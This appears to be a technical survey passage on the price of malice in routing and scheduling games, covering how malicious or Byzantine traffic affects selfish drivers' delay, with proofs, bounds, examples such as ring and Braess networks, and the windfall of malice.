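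A larger malicious flow may exceed the equilibrium load on some link. Even then, it cannot raise the selfish drivers' delay on parallel links as long as its loads are fixed. If their delay rose, every link that carried traffic before would have to carry more, which is impossible because the total traffic is the same. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a similar argument for their planner, who can avoid the links that malicious traffic has overfilled and fill the others up to their equilibrium loads.

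They also found that with linear latencies aₑx + bₑ on parallel links, the malicious player can do no better against the planner than to route its traffic selfishly, as if there were no other traffic on the network. Its traffic takes the links where aₑgₑ + bₑ is lowest. The planner equalises marginal cost, 2aₑfₑ + aₑgₑ + bₑ, across the links it uses. The links with malicious traffic therefore have the highest aₑfₑ, which is B for a linear latency. In this setting, a malicious player does no more harm than the same amount of selfish traffic would.

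### One long route across many short ones

Babaioff and colleagues constructed a network in which the malicious player does have a reason to use empty links. It has m routes from origin to destination, each with three links. The middle link has latency ℓ(x) and the outer two have latency 0. Extra links of latency 0 lead from the end of each middle link to the start of the next, so a driver can pass through all m middle links in turn. Selfish drivers never do this, because they need only one middle link to reach the destination.

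The long route contains every link whose latency can rise, so it is a malicious best response whatever the selfish drivers do. Let the total traffic be mX, and let a share ε of it be malicious. The selfish drivers split evenly over the short routes, with (1 − ε)X on each, while all the malicious traffic, εmX, crosses every middle link. The load on a middle link is

(1 − ε)X + εmX = X + ε(m − 1)X

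A driver who turns malicious joins m middle links but leaves the one it used before, hence the factor m − 1. Measured as a rate, the price of malice is

lim [ℓ(X + ε(m − 1)X) − ℓ(X)] / (ε ℓ(X)) = (m − 1) · Xℓ′(X)/ℓ(X), as ε → 0

The fraction Xℓ′(X)/ℓ(X) is the percentage by which latency rises when load rises by 1 per cent. Its largest value over the loads from 0 to 1 is the relative slope of ℓ, written d. If X is a load at which the fraction reaches this value, then

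price of malice = d(m − 1)

For ℓ(x) = x the relative slope is 1, and for a power xᵖ it is p.

With five routes and one unit of traffic, each middle link carries 0.2 units when there is no malicious traffic. If 1 per cent of the traffic turns malicious, each middle link carries 0.198 units of selfish traffic and 0.01 of malicious traffic, or 0.208 in total. This raises the selfish drivers' delay by 4 per cent if latency is linear and by about 17 per cent if it is x⁴. If half the traffic turns malicious, each middle link carries 0.6 units, and the delay is three times its original level with linear latency and 81 times with x⁴.

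The price of malice has no upper limit across all networks. It can be large because latencies are steep or because one route crosses many others. The second cause cannot make the price of anarchy large, since the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for linear latencies on a network of any size.

### How the shape of the network limits the harm

Babaioff and colleagues listed finding an upper bound on the price of malice as an open problem. In *Playing the Wrong Game*, Meir and Parkes (2014) later proved a bound on the selfish drivers' delay. The bound depends on the shape of the network and requires no assumption about the aims of the other traffic, so it covers Byzantine players as well as malicious ones.

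A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the origin from the destination, and it is minimal if every link in it is necessary. The serial-parallel width k of a network is the largest number of links that a route and a minimal cut have in common. In the network with m short routes, the middle links form a minimal cut and the long route contains them all, so the width is m. Braess's network with the shortcut has width 2. A network without cycles has width 1 exactly when it is series-parallel.

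The theorem compares the actual game, which has one unit of traffic, with a game on the same network that has k units, all selfish. The selfish drivers' delay is never higher in the actual game than in the larger one.

To prove this, suppose it were higher. Then every route in use in the larger game would contain a link that has a higher latency, and therefore a higher load, in the actual game. Together, these links block every route that the k units use, so all k units must cross them. The loads on some minimal cut among these links therefore add up to more than k units in the actual game. Since that game has only one unit of traffic, some driver's route must share more than k links with the cut, which contradicts the definition of k.

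When k is 1, the two games have the same amount of traffic, so the other players cannot raise the selfish drivers' delay. Meir and Parkes conclude that the price of malice is 0 on every series-parallel network, although it can be negative on other networks. Where a series-parallel network branches, an empty branch adds nothing to B, so the malicious player loses nothing by staying on links that selfish drivers use.

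Conversely, every acyclic network that is not series-parallel has a positive price of malice for some choice of latencies. One such choice gives latency x to each of k links that lie on the same route and in the same minimal cut, a constant latency of 2 to the other links of the cut, and latency 0 to all remaining links. Selfish drivers cross the cut once and spread evenly over the k links, while the malicious player takes the route that contains all of them, so the price of malice is k − 1.

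This settles which network shapes allow a positive price of malice, but whether a particular network has one still depends on its latencies. In Braess's network with its usual latencies, malicious drivers take the shortcut as selfish ones do, so they change nothing. If the two links with constant latency 1 had latency 0 instead, selfish drivers would split over the two outer routes while malicious drivers would still take the shortcut, and the price of malice would be 1.

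For linear latencies, the theorem also gives a bound relative to the optimum. Multiplying every load by k multiplies a linear latency by at most k, so the best average delay for k units is at most k times the best for one unit. Selfish routing raises the average delay by at most a third. The selfish drivers' average delay is therefore at most (4/3)k times the malice-free optimum, whatever share of the traffic is malicious. Any such bound must grow in proportion to k, because on the network with m short routes the delay approaches m times the optimum as the malicious share approaches 1.

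The bound is much less informative when the malicious share is small, because it is the same for one malicious driver in a million as for half the traffic. When k is 2 or more, it therefore puts no limit on the price of malice as a rate. In the conference version of the work, Meir and Parkes (2018) listed finding a bound that becomes negligible when there is little adversarial traffic as a remaining challenge. Babaioff and colleagues had hoped for an upper bound in terms of the relative slope and the length of the longest route.

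### Two links and a coin toss

Meir and Parkes's theorem assumes that the other traffic puts a fixed load on each link. A malicious player that chooses its routes at random can raise the selfish drivers' delay even on two parallel links. In some games the malicious player has to randomise, because no equilibrium with fixed routes exists.

Babaioff and colleagues show this with two links that both have latency x². One unit of traffic is selfish and one unit is malicious. If the selfish drivers put an amount a on the first link and the malicious player puts b there, the total selfish delay is

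C = a(a + b)² + (1 − a)(2 − a − b)²

This is a parabola in b that opens upwards, because the coefficient of b² is a + (1 − a) = 1. Its maximum on the interval from 0 to 1 is therefore at an endpoint, so the malicious player does the most damage by sending its whole unit over one link. The selfish drivers then all take the other link, and the malicious player would do more damage by following them. The same thing happens in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

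An equilibrium exists if the malicious player tosses a fair coin to choose its link. The selfish drivers then split evenly, and each link has a load of 1/2 or 3/2 with equal probability. The expected delay of a selfish driver is

½ · (1/2)² + ½ · (3/2)² = 1.25

Without malice, two units of selfish traffic would split evenly and have a delay of 1. With the malicious player, the only equilibrium is for the selfish drivers to split evenly and the malicious player to choose a link by flipping a fair coin. If the selfish drivers split unevenly, the malicious player would always choose the link with more of them, and if the coin were biased, the selfish drivers would not split evenly.

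The average load on each link is 1, as it would be without malice, so the extra delay comes entirely from the uncertainty. For latency x², the expected latency equals the latency at the average load plus the variance of the load, which is 1/4 here. If a share α of the two units is malicious, the variance is α² and the selfish drivers' delay is 1 + α². A malicious share of 1 per cent raises this delay by only 0.01 per cent. The price of malice as a rate is still 0, as it must be on parallel links, but it does not reflect the 25 per cent increase in delay when half the traffic is malicious.

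### Why an equilibrium always exists

When all drivers are selfish, an equilibrium exists because the potential function has a minimum. With a malicious player there is no such function, because it would guarantee an equilibrium in fixed routes, and these games do not always have one. Babaioff and colleagues model the situation as a game between two players. One chooses the entire selfish flow f to minimise Φ(f, g), the potential of the game that g induces among the selfish drivers, and the other chooses the malicious flow g to maximise C(f, g). A flow minimises the potential exactly when it is an equilibrium for the selfish drivers, so this game has the same equilibria as the original.

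They proved that a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, exists whenever all latencies are continuous and concave. A concave latency never gets steeper as load rises, and linear latencies are a special case. The proof uses a standard consequence of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem: a game with finitely many players has a pure equilibrium if each player's set of choices is convex, closed and bounded, and each player's payoff is continuous and concave in that player's own choice. The set of possible flows is convex, closed and bounded. The first player's payoff is −Φ, which is concave in f because Φ is convex. The second player's payoff, C, is concave in g when the latencies are concave. This last condition fails on the two links with latency x².

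Babaioff and colleagues proved that, for general continuous latencies, an equilibrium exists in which only the malicious player randomises. They first consider strictly increasing latencies. A 1952 theorem by Irving Glicksberg guarantees an equilibrium if both players may randomise. Because the latencies are strictly increasing, the potential is strictly convex in f, so the average of several flows gives the first player a lower expected potential than a random choice among them. The first player therefore does not randomise at equilibrium.

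If some latencies have flat stretches, adding x/n to every latency makes them all strictly increasing, and the modified game has an equilibrium for each n. A subsequence of these equilibria converges as n grows, and its limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

The argument for concave latencies also answers a question about the game between a planner and a malicious player. Chakrabarty and colleagues proved that this game has a pure equilibrium on parallel links with linear latencies. They believed that the result would not extend to general networks, although they had no counterexample. In fact it does extend. On any network with linear latencies, the planner's cost is

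C(f, g) = Σₑ fₑ(aₑ(fₑ + gₑ) + bₑ)

This is convex in the planner's flow f and linear in the malicious flow g, so both payoffs meet the condition for a pure equilibrium.

### One malicious player or a crowd

In the model of Karakostas and Viglas, each malicious user is too small to change any load noticeably and takes a route with the largest B(P). An equilibrium therefore has to satisfy only the rule about B. A single malicious player can also compare its flow with entirely different flows.

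With concave latencies this makes no difference. C is then concave in g, so if no small shift of malicious traffic increases the damage, no large shift does either. The earlier work of Karakostas and Viglas therefore implies that a pure equilibrium exists in this case, but Babaioff and colleagues gave their own, simpler proof.

The models differ on the two links with latency x². If the selfish and malicious traffic both split evenly, B is the same on both links, so no tiny malicious user can do more damage by switching. This is an equilibrium for the crowd, and the selfish drivers' delay is 1, the same as without malice. A single player who moves all the malicious traffic to one link raises that delay to 1.25. The crowd could not do this by having each user toss a separate coin to choose a link, because about half the users would end up on each.

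The crowd's equilibrium is also fragile. When selfish traffic is evenly split, the malicious users do the least damage by splitting evenly too. If slightly more of them were on the first link, B would be higher there and other malicious users would have a reason to join them. The harmless outcome therefore depends on the malicious users staying almost perfectly balanced, and they would do more damage if they could agree on a link.

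Karakostas and Viglas proved bounds on the selfish-to-coordinated ratio, D(α)/K(α). For linear latencies, the results above imply that D(α)/K(α) ≤ 4/3 for every malicious share and every network. If the malicious flow g from the equilibrium with selfish drivers is held fixed, the induced latencies aₑx + (aₑgₑ + bₑ) are still linear, so a planner could lower the drivers' total latency by at most a quarter. A malicious player who responds to the planner does at least as much damage as g, so the reduction is still at most a quarter.

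### Finding an equilibrium

Babaioff and colleagues noted that their existence proof places the problem of computing an equilibrium in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. They asked whether the problem is also PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any in the class. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) proves membership using one optimisation problem to compute the selfish drivers' best response and another for the malicious player's. Membership only limits how hard the problem can be, so this proof does not establish completeness.

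For linear latencies the problem is much easier, because both sides are in effect competing over the same quantity. The potential of the induced game is

Φ(f, g) = Σₑ (½aₑfₑ² + aₑfₑgₑ + bₑfₑ)

and C(f, g) equals Φ(f, g) plus Σₑ ½aₑfₑ². The added term does not contain g, so the malicious player maximises C exactly when it maximises Φ. The selfish drivers' equilibrium minimises the same Φ. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

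On a network without cycles, one can therefore find an equilibrium in polynomial time by solving a convex quadratic program. For a given selfish flow, the malicious player sends all its traffic along the route with the largest sum of aₑfₑ, and linear constraints can express that sum. Solving the program gives the selfish flow that minimises the resulting value of Φ.

When latencies are linear, all equilibria also have the same selfish delay C. The game is zero-sum with payoff Φ, so Φ has the same value at every equilibrium. Since Φ is strictly convex in fₑ wherever aₑ is positive, the selfish loads on those links are also the same at every equilibrium, and so is the term Σₑ ½aₑfₑ². C is the sum of Φ and this term, so it is the same at every equilibrium.

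With nonlinear latencies, C and Φ depend on g in different ways, so neither argument works and different equilibria may have different selfish delays. Babaioff and colleagues suspected that finding the equilibrium with the largest or smallest price of malice may be NP-complete, which would rule out a fast general method unless P equals NP.

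## Malicious players among a finite number of drivers or jobs

When a game has finitely many players, a single malicious one can noticeably slow the others down, and they may not know which player it is. In Gairing's model, players know only how likely each of the others is to be malicious. His main results show how the harm grows with Δ, the expected number of malicious players, when latencies are linear.

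### Two plans for every player

Each player's malicious plan is the route that would do the most damage given all the other players' plans, so no single adversary coordinates the malicious plans.

A selfish player knows that it will use its own route, so it counts itself as a full unit of load. It counts every other player only in proportion to the probability that the player will be there. If the others put an expected selfish load d and an expected malicious load g on a link, the player's delay on that link is

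ℓ(d + g + 1)

Suppose each of ten players is malicious with probability 0.1, and every malicious player uses a certain link. If only one player uses that link when selfish, that player expects a load of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 there.

With linear latencies, the delay at the expected load is also the expected delay, which is not true of latencies such as x².

### What a selfish player could do instead

Gairing proved an upper bound for games with linear latencies in which all players are malicious with the same probability. At any equilibrium, the average delay of the selfish players is at most

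Δ + (3 + √(5 + 4Δ))/2

times the lowest possible average delay without malice. He adapted the method that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had used to prove the 5/2 bound for games without malice, which compares each player's delay with what it would be on that player's optimal route.

Let mₑ be the number of players on link e in the best malice-free routing, and dₑ the expected number of selfish players on it at equilibrium. A selfish player that switched to its optimal route would find at most dₑ selfish players and Δ malicious players, in expectation, on each link, and would add one unit of load itself. Since it has no reason to switch, its equilibrium delay is at most the sum of aₑ(dₑ + Δ + 1) + bₑ over the links of that route. Adding this up for all players gives

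D ≤ Σₑ mₑ(aₑ(Δ + 1) + bₑ) + Σₑ aₑdₑmₑ

where D is the sum of the delays that the players expect if they are selfish. The first sum is at most (Δ + 1) · OPT, where OPT is the lowest possible total delay without malice, because mₑ is a whole number and so never exceeds mₑ². For the second sum, Gairing uses an inequality that holds for every positive c:

dm ≤ c·d² + m²/(4c)

The sum of aₑdₑ² over all links is at most D, and the sum of aₑmₑ² is at most OPT. Therefore D ≤ (Δ + 1 + 1/(4c)) · OPT + cD, which rearranges to

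D/OPT ≤ (Δ + 1 + 1/(4c)) / (1 − c)

The best choice of c gives Gairing's bound. For Δ = 1, the best choice is c = 1/4, and the ratio is at most 3 ÷ (3/4) = 4. The same steps work for players who choose their routes at random, if we take averages over their choices.

The only fact this proof uses about the malicious players is that they put a load of at most Δ on each link, so the bound would also hold if they weren't trying to do damage.

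When the probabilities differ, the proof gives a slightly weaker bound, larger by a factor of (1 − p_min) · n/(n − Δ), where n is the number of players and p_min is the smallest of their probabilities. If one player out of ten is certain to be malicious and the others are certain to be selfish, this factor is 10/9, and the bound rises from 4 to about 4.4.

### Detours around a ring

To show that the harm really can grow this fast, Gairing arranged n players in a ring. Each player has two links of its own, a g-link with latency αx and an h-link with latency x. It can choose between three options:

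- the direct route, which consists of its own two links
- the detour, which consists of the next player's two links and the h-link of the player after that
- the grand tour, which contains every link in the game

Malicious players always take the grand tour, and selfish players never do. Without malicious players, the best outcome is for everyone to take the direct route, which gives each player a delay of α + 1.

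Gairing sets α = (1 + (n − 1)p)/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a player is malicious, so that a selfish player is indifferent between the detour and the direct route when all the other selfish players take the detour. With Δ = 1 and a large number of players, α is close to 2. A player on its detour finds a load of 2 on the g-link (itself and one expected malicious player) and a load of 3 on each h-link, which another selfish player also uses. Its delay is 2 × 2 + 3 + 3 = 10. On its direct route it would find loads of 3 and 4, for a delay of 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. It is therefore an equilibrium for all selfish players to take the detour, although the best delay without malice is 3.

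The detours cause only part of this increase. Even if all the selfish players took their direct routes, one expected malicious player would double the load on every link and raise their delay from 3 to 6. The detours raise it further, to 10.

Gairing concluded from this family of games that the worst-case ratio is at least Δ + 2. His formula for the ratio in the ring gives a little more. As n grows and Δ stays fixed, it approaches

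Δ + 2 + 1/(Δ + 2)

For Δ = 0 this is 5/2, the price of anarchy without malice. The table compares it with the upper bound. Dividing both by 5/2 gives the range for the price of malice.

| Expected number of malicious players, Δ | Ratio in the ring | Upper bound | Price of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 1.33 to 1.60 |
| 10 | 12.08 | 14.85 | 4.83 to 5.94 |
| 100 | 102.01 | 111.56 | 40.80 to 44.62 |

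The upper bound for Δ = 0 is slightly above the true value because Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used an inequality for whole numbers, whereas expected loads can be fractions.

The price of malice therefore grows in proportion to Δ and depends on the number of malicious players rather than their share of all players. One expected malicious player among a million can do as much harm as one among a hundred, because the grand tour passes through every link, however many links there are. The gap between the two bounds grows roughly as the square root of Δ, and Gairing conjectured that the true ratio exceeds Δ by at most a constant.

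### Jobs that never settle

In scheduling, each job uses a single machine, so a malicious job cannot burden many machines at once, as a malicious driver can burden many roads by taking a long route. It can still prevent the other jobs from settling. Without malice, the potential function guarantees a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises, but with malice there may be none. Gairing proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even if every latency has the form ax and all jobs are malicious with the same probability p, for any p strictly between 0 and 1. The result also holds if only one job can be malicious.

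His proof uses two jobs, a cat and a mouse, and three identical machines with latency x. The cat, which may be malicious, can use only these three machines, while the mouse can also use a fourth with the same latency. If the mouse is on one of the three, the cat's malicious plan is to join it. The cat's two plans cover at most two machines, so one of the three is empty and the mouse would rather move to it. The cat would then change its malicious plan to follow. The chase ends only if the mouse has the fourth machine to itself.

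Gairing connects this pair to a logic formula made up of clauses, each true if at least one of its conditions holds. Each variable has a job that chooses between two machines of latency (2 − p)x, and this choice makes the variable true or false. Each clause has a job that can use a machine without sharing it with a variable's job only if one of the clause's conditions holds. An additional slow machine attracts the malicious plans of all jobs except the cat, so those plans do not interfere.

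If some choice of values for the variables makes every clause true, each variable's job has a machine to itself and a delay of 2 − p. Joining the mouse would give it the same delay, so it stays where it is. If no such choice exists, some clause's job must share a machine with a variable's job. The variable's job then has a delay of at least (2 − p)² and prefers to join the mouse on the fourth machine, so the mouse leaves and the chase starts again. A pure equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the formula can be made true, and deciding whether a formula can be made true is a standard NP-complete problem. Gairing also showed that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists remains NP-complete if each job can use at most four machines and at most three jobs can use each machine.

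The question is easy when all machines are identical, every job can use any of them, and all jobs are malicious with the same positive probability p. A pure equilibrium then exists if and only if p is at most 1/2 and one of these conditions holds:

- there are exactly two machines
- the number of jobs is a multiple of the number of machines

Suppose there are two jobs and two machines, each machine with latency x. Each job uses its own machine when selfish and the other job's machine when malicious. A selfish job then has an expected delay of 1 + p. If it switched machines, it would meet the other job whenever that job was selfish, and its expected delay would be 1 + (1 − p). Staying is therefore at least as good as switching only if p is at most 1/2.

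With four jobs on three such machines, there is no pure equilibrium even when p is tiny. Suppose that, when selfish, two jobs share one machine and the other two have a machine each. Those other two would both choose the shared machine when malicious. A selfish job on the shared machine then has a delay of at least 2 + p, but moving to another machine would reduce it to at most 2. Less even arrangements are not equilibria either.

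Gairing expected that a fast method also exists for machines with different linear latencies, as long as every job can use every machine, but he left this open. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium with random choices, so one always exists here. The upper bound covers these equilibria as well.

### Players without regret

An equilibrium can be hard to compute, and players who cannot find one may never reach it. It is an even less natural prediction when some of the players are Byzantine, since they need not respond to anything. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, therefore assumed something weaker about selfish players. The players repeat the game for T rounds. A player's regret is its average delay minus the average delay it would have had on the best single route, if it had taken that route in every round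 and the others had made the same choices as before:

regret = (average delay) − (average delay on the best fixed route)

A player has no regret if this difference tends to zero or below as T grows. Simple learning algorithms achieve this without knowing what the other players want. In some settings their regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

Players have no regret at an equilibrium, but they can also have none without reaching one. Suppose two players repeatedly choose between links A and B, both with latency x. The first cycles through A, A, B, B and the second through A, B, B, A. They are on the same link in half the rounds, so each has an average delay of 1.5. Either player would also have averaged 1.5 by always taking A or always taking B, so neither has any regret, even though both would have had a delay of 1 if they had always chosen different links.

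The price of total anarchy is the social cost of the worst no-regret play divided by the lowest possible social cost. Blum and colleagues showed that it is 5/2 for atomic games with linear latencies and players of equal size, the same as the price of anarchy. Assuming no regret instead of equilibrium does not worsen the bound, because the proof of 5/2 uses only the fact that each player's delay is no more than it would be if that player switched to its route in the optimal solution. For a player without regret, this holds on average over time.

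The price of total anarchy can exceed the price of anarchy. If the social cost is the load on the busiest of n identical machines, the price of anarchy grows only as log n/log log n, but the price of total anarchy grows at least as fast as √n. Players can take turns overloading different machines, so some machine is always very busy even though each player's average delay stays low.

The no-regret condition concerns only one player's record, so it still makes sense when other players behave arbitrarily. Blum and colleagues applied it to a game in which k sellers choose each day where to put their souvenir stands, and each of n tourists buys from the first stand on the way. Over time, a seller without regret averages at least n/(2k − 2) sales a day, which is more than half of an equal share, however the other sellers behave. They proved a similar guarantee for a class of games in which additional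 players can never reduce the total benefit. They also noted that Byzantine players can do unlimited damage in some other games.

The assumption that players learn from long-run averages matters. They might instead keep switching to whichever route is best at the moment. Blum and Mansour studied such players in routing, scheduling and other games with a potential function. They found that in some cases even extremely small fluctuations in costs can lead to outcomes with a much higher social cost, while in others the process remains stable.

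### Byzantine players in linear games

In a routing game, additional players can only increase delay, so any guarantee has to weaken as the number of Byzantine players grows. Roth (2008), in *The Price of Malice in Linear Congestion Games*, applied the no-regret approach to this setting. He assumed only that the selfish players have no regret. The Byzantine players may behave in any way, including changing their routes every round or anticipating how the others will learn.

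Gairing's proof needs only small changes to give a bound under these assumptions. Suppose b Byzantine players join n selfish ones, and each can add at most one unit of load to any link. A selfish player on its optimal route would then meet at most b Byzantine players on each link in every round. Replacing Δ by b, and equilibrium delays by averages over time, leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. The selfish players' total delay is therefore at most

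b + (3 + √(5 + 4b))/2

times the lowest total delay they could have without the Byzantine players. A single Byzantine player can raise this ratio to 4 at most, however many selfish players there are.

The bound has to grow in proportion to b. Suppose there are n links with latency x, one for each selfish player, and another route that runs through all of them. If b Byzantine players take that route, every selfish player's delay rises from 1 to 1 + b. No selfish player has any regret, because every other link would be slower.

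On parallel links, each Byzantine player can add load to only one link at a time, and the guarantee is much stronger. The optimum spreads the selfish players so that no link is much more vulnerable than the others. To see this, take two links e and f that both carry players in the optimum, and suppose all players can use both. Moving one player from e to f cannot lower the total delay, so

aₑ(2mₑ − 1) + bₑ ≤ a_f(2m_f + 1) + b_f

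Here bₑ and b_f are the constant parts of the latencies. The left side is at least aₑmₑ, and the right side is at most 3a_f m_f + b_f. Averaging the right side over all n selfish players in the optimum shows that aₑmₑ is at most 3 · OPT/n. This limits the delay that one Byzantine player can add to the comparison with the optimal routes, and b of them can add at most 3b · OPT/n. Combined with the whole-number inequality behind the 5/2 bound, this gives a total selfish delay of at most

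(5/2 + 9b/(2n)) · OPT

The constants are loose, but the second term depends on the ratio of Byzantine to selfish players, so one Byzantine job among a thousand selfish ones raises the bound only from 2.5 to 2.5045. On a general network, by contrast, one Byzantine player can double everyone's delay even among a thousand selfish ones.

### A dispatcher with hostile work on its machines

Parallel machines also limit the damage when a planner routes all the non-malicious work and a malicious opponent routes the remaining share α. With linear latencies, the cost of malice is then at most 1 + α/2.

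Chakrabarty and colleagues prove this for a planner that multiplies the malice-free optimal loads yₖ by 1 − α. The opponent does the most damage by putting all its work on a machine where aₖyₖ is largest. If this is machine 1, the planner's total delay is

(1 − α) · [(1 − α) · OPT + α(a₁y₁ + Σₖ bₖyₖ)]

It remains to show that the expression in round brackets after α is at most (3/2) · OPT. In the optimum, all machines in use have the same marginal cost, 2aₖyₖ + bₖ. Multiplying this equality by yₖ and adding up over the machines gives

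a₁y₁ + Σₖ bₖyₖ = OPT + ½ Σₖ (bₖ − b₁)yₖ

The last sum is at most OPT, because the constant parts of the latencies contribute no more than OPT to the total delay. The planner's total is therefore at most (1 − α)(1 + α/2) · OPT. Dividing by the planner's share, 1 − α, gives the bound.

The planner can often do better than this proportional strategy. Suppose one machine has a constant latency of 1, the other has latency 10x, and half the work is malicious. The proportional strategy raises the planner's average delay to about 24 per cent above the optimum, close to the bound of 25 per cent. If the planner instead puts all its work on the first machine, its average delay is only about 3 per cent above the optimum.

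The bound no longer holds if one additional route runs through all the links. With m links of latency x, the opponent does best to send its whole share along that route, and the planner's average delay rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)α

With 100 links and a malicious share of 1 per cent, this factor is 1.99. Without the additional route it could not exceed 1.005.

In most of the larger networks that Chakrabarty and colleagues examined, the opponent did best by making the fastest route as slow as possible, and no longer by routing its work selfishly.

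## How malicious players can reduce delay

Malicious players sometimes reduce the selfish players' delay. They pick the routes that would do the most damage if the selfish players stayed where they are. But the selfish players then change their own routes, which can reduce their delay by more than the attack adds. This is possible because selfish equilibria are often already inefficient. Babaioff and colleagues called the effect the windfall of malice.

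### Pushing drivers off an overused route

Braess's network has no windfall, because malicious drivers take the same route through the shortcut, s–v–w–t, as selfish ones. The selfish drivers would be better off with a slower shortcut, but extra traffic can't slow it because its latency is 0 at any load.

Babaioff and colleagues replaced the shortcut with a small network that traffic can slow down. Drivers can now get from v to w through either of two new points, p and q. The links v→p and q→w have rising latencies, and the links p→w and v→q have latency 0, so each way through the centre includes one link that can clog. Another link of latency 0 leads from p to q, so a driver who goes v–p–q–w crosses both. The latencies are

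ℓ₁(x) = ½xᵈ on the end links, s→v and w→t

ℓ₂(x) = ½(2x)ᵈ on the middle links, v→p and q→w

The links v→t and s→w keep their constant latency of 1. They provide two outer routes, each with one end link.

Without malice, the entire unit of traffic goes through the centre, half through p and half through q. Each end link carries 1 and each middle link carries 1/2, so all four have latency 1/2 and every trip takes 3/2. An outer route also takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, so no driver gains by switching.

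When a share ε of the traffic turns malicious, it takes the route s–v–p–q–w–t, which contains every link whose latency can rise and so does the most damage whatever the selfish drivers do. If the selfish drivers all stayed in the centre, the end links would still carry 1, but the load on each middle link would rise from 1/2 to (1 + ε)/2. The centre would then be slower than the outer routes, so some selfish drivers leave it. Each one who leaves uses one end link instead of two, which speeds up the end links. An outer route takes 1 plus the latency of an end link, so every selfish trip becomes faster too.

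To find the size of the gain, let y be the load on each end link. Each middle link then carries y − ½ + ε/2. Selfish drivers use both the centre and the direct link from s to w, so both must take the same time:

ℓ₁(y) + ℓ₂(y − ½ + ε/2) = 1

At ε = 0 the slope of ℓ₁ is d/2 and the slope of ℓ₂ is d. If y falls at rate r as ε grows, the sum stays at 1 only if (d/2)r = d(½ − r), which gives r = 1/3. The selfish delay, 1 + ℓ₁(y), therefore falls at rate d/6. Dividing by the original delay of 3/2 gives

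price of malice = −d/9

With linear latencies, the selfish delay is 3/2 − ε/6. It falls to 1.4 when 60 per cent of the traffic is malicious and the last selfish drivers leave the centre. A larger malicious share only adds load to the end links, so the delay rises back towards 1.5. Closing the centre would help more than malice does, reducing everyone's delay to 1.25.

The network has six points and nine links for every d, so the windfall has no upper limit even in a network of fixed size. Babaioff and colleagues contrast this with Braess's paradox, for which Roughgarden had shown that removing links reduces delay by at most a factor that depends on the size of the network, however steep the latencies. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the windfall measures the reduction in delay per unit of malicious traffic, while Roughgarden's bound applies to the ratio of the delays before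 and after links are removed. Selfish drivers use the outer routes whenever there is malicious traffic, so their delay never falls below 1, and malice can reduce it by at most a third. Steeper latencies only lower the amount of malicious traffic needed for a given reduction. When 10 per cent of the traffic is malicious, the delay falls from 1.5 to about 1.48 for d = 1 and to about 1.35 for d = 10.

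The centre on its own is a small version of the network in which one long route crosses many short ones. Malice only does harm there, and the price of malice for two short routes is d. Malice helps in the full network only because the selfish drivers overuse the centre and have better routes available. It cannot help on series-parallel networks, where Meir and Parkes showed that the price of malice is 0. Babaioff and colleagues left open which other networks have a windfall.

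### Removing a bad equilibrium

In a nonatomic game without malice, all equilibria have the same cost, so the −d/9 is an improvement on all of them. In a game with finitely many players, malice can also lower the worst equilibrium cost by eliminating the worst equilibrium.

Gairing showed this with three players on his ring, where every link has latency x. Each player can take its direct route of two links, a detour over three links from the other players' direct routes, or a route over all six links. Suppose there is no malice and everyone takes the detour. Each player is alone on one link and shares each of the other two with one other player, so its delay is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If it switched to its direct route, the loads there would be 2 and 3, so its delay would still be 5. The detours are therefore an equilibrium, although each player's delay would be only 2 if everyone took their direct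 routes.

Now let each player be malicious with probability p. Malicious players take the grand tour, so a selfish player expects an additional load of 2p on every link. This makes longer routes less attractive. If the other two take the detour when selfish, a player's detour now has an expected delay of 5 + 4p, and its direct route has one of 5 + p. Whatever the others do, the direct route is better by at least 3p. The only equilibrium for any positive p is therefore the one in which all selfish players go direct, with a delay of

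2(1 + 2p) = 2 + 4p

If each player is malicious with a probability of 1 per cent, the delay in the worst equilibrium falls from 5 to 2.04. The delay stays below 5 until that probability reaches 3/4.

Gairing defines the windfall as the delay in the worst equilibrium without malice divided by the delay in the worst equilibrium with it. In this example the windfall is 5/(2 + 4p), which approaches 5/2 as p approaches 0. It cannot exceed 5/2 in any game with linear latencies and equal probabilities of malice. A player's malicious plan does at least as much damage as their selfish plan would, so the selfish players do no better than if everyone followed their selfish plans, and therefore no better than the optimum. The windfall is thus at most the price of anarchy, which is 5/2 for these games.

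However, the direct routes were already an equilibrium without malicious players, with a delay of 2. If players were already using those routes, malice raises their delay to 2 + 4p. The windfall exists only if they would otherwise have stayed on the detours, which there is good reason to doubt.

### How fragile the worst equilibria are

Suppose there is no malice, but a player is unsure what the other two will do and thinks they will go direct with probabilities q₂ and q₃. Its detour then takes longer than its direct route by

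2(q₂ + q₃)

The two routes tie only if both other players are certain to take the detour. If there is any doubt about this, the direct route is better. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, describe the detours as "almost everywhere strictly dominated". Malice is therefore only one of many disturbances that would remove this equilibrium. A small chance that someone takes the direct route by mistake would also remove it.

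The potential function shows the same thing. It is 12 when all three players take the detour, 12 when one goes direct, 10 when two do and 6 when all do. Improving switches lower the potential, yet this equilibrium is at its maximum. Piliouras and colleagues proved that players who adjust gradually move away from it, provided they start by giving every route some probability and the potential falls whenever they are out of equilibrium. The bad equilibrium of the four-player triangle, which also reaches the 5/2 bound, is more like a saddle point. Players who start near it may stay there for a while before moving towards the optimum.

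These results concern particular textbook games. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved a more general result in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*. It covers the class of all games with a given number of equally large players and latencies built from a given set of convex, nondecreasing functions. If a game in this class has a pure equilibrium that reaches the worst ratio in the class, every player is indifferent between its equilibrium route and its optimal route. The theorem also holds with tolls, if the toll on each link depends only on that link's latency function.

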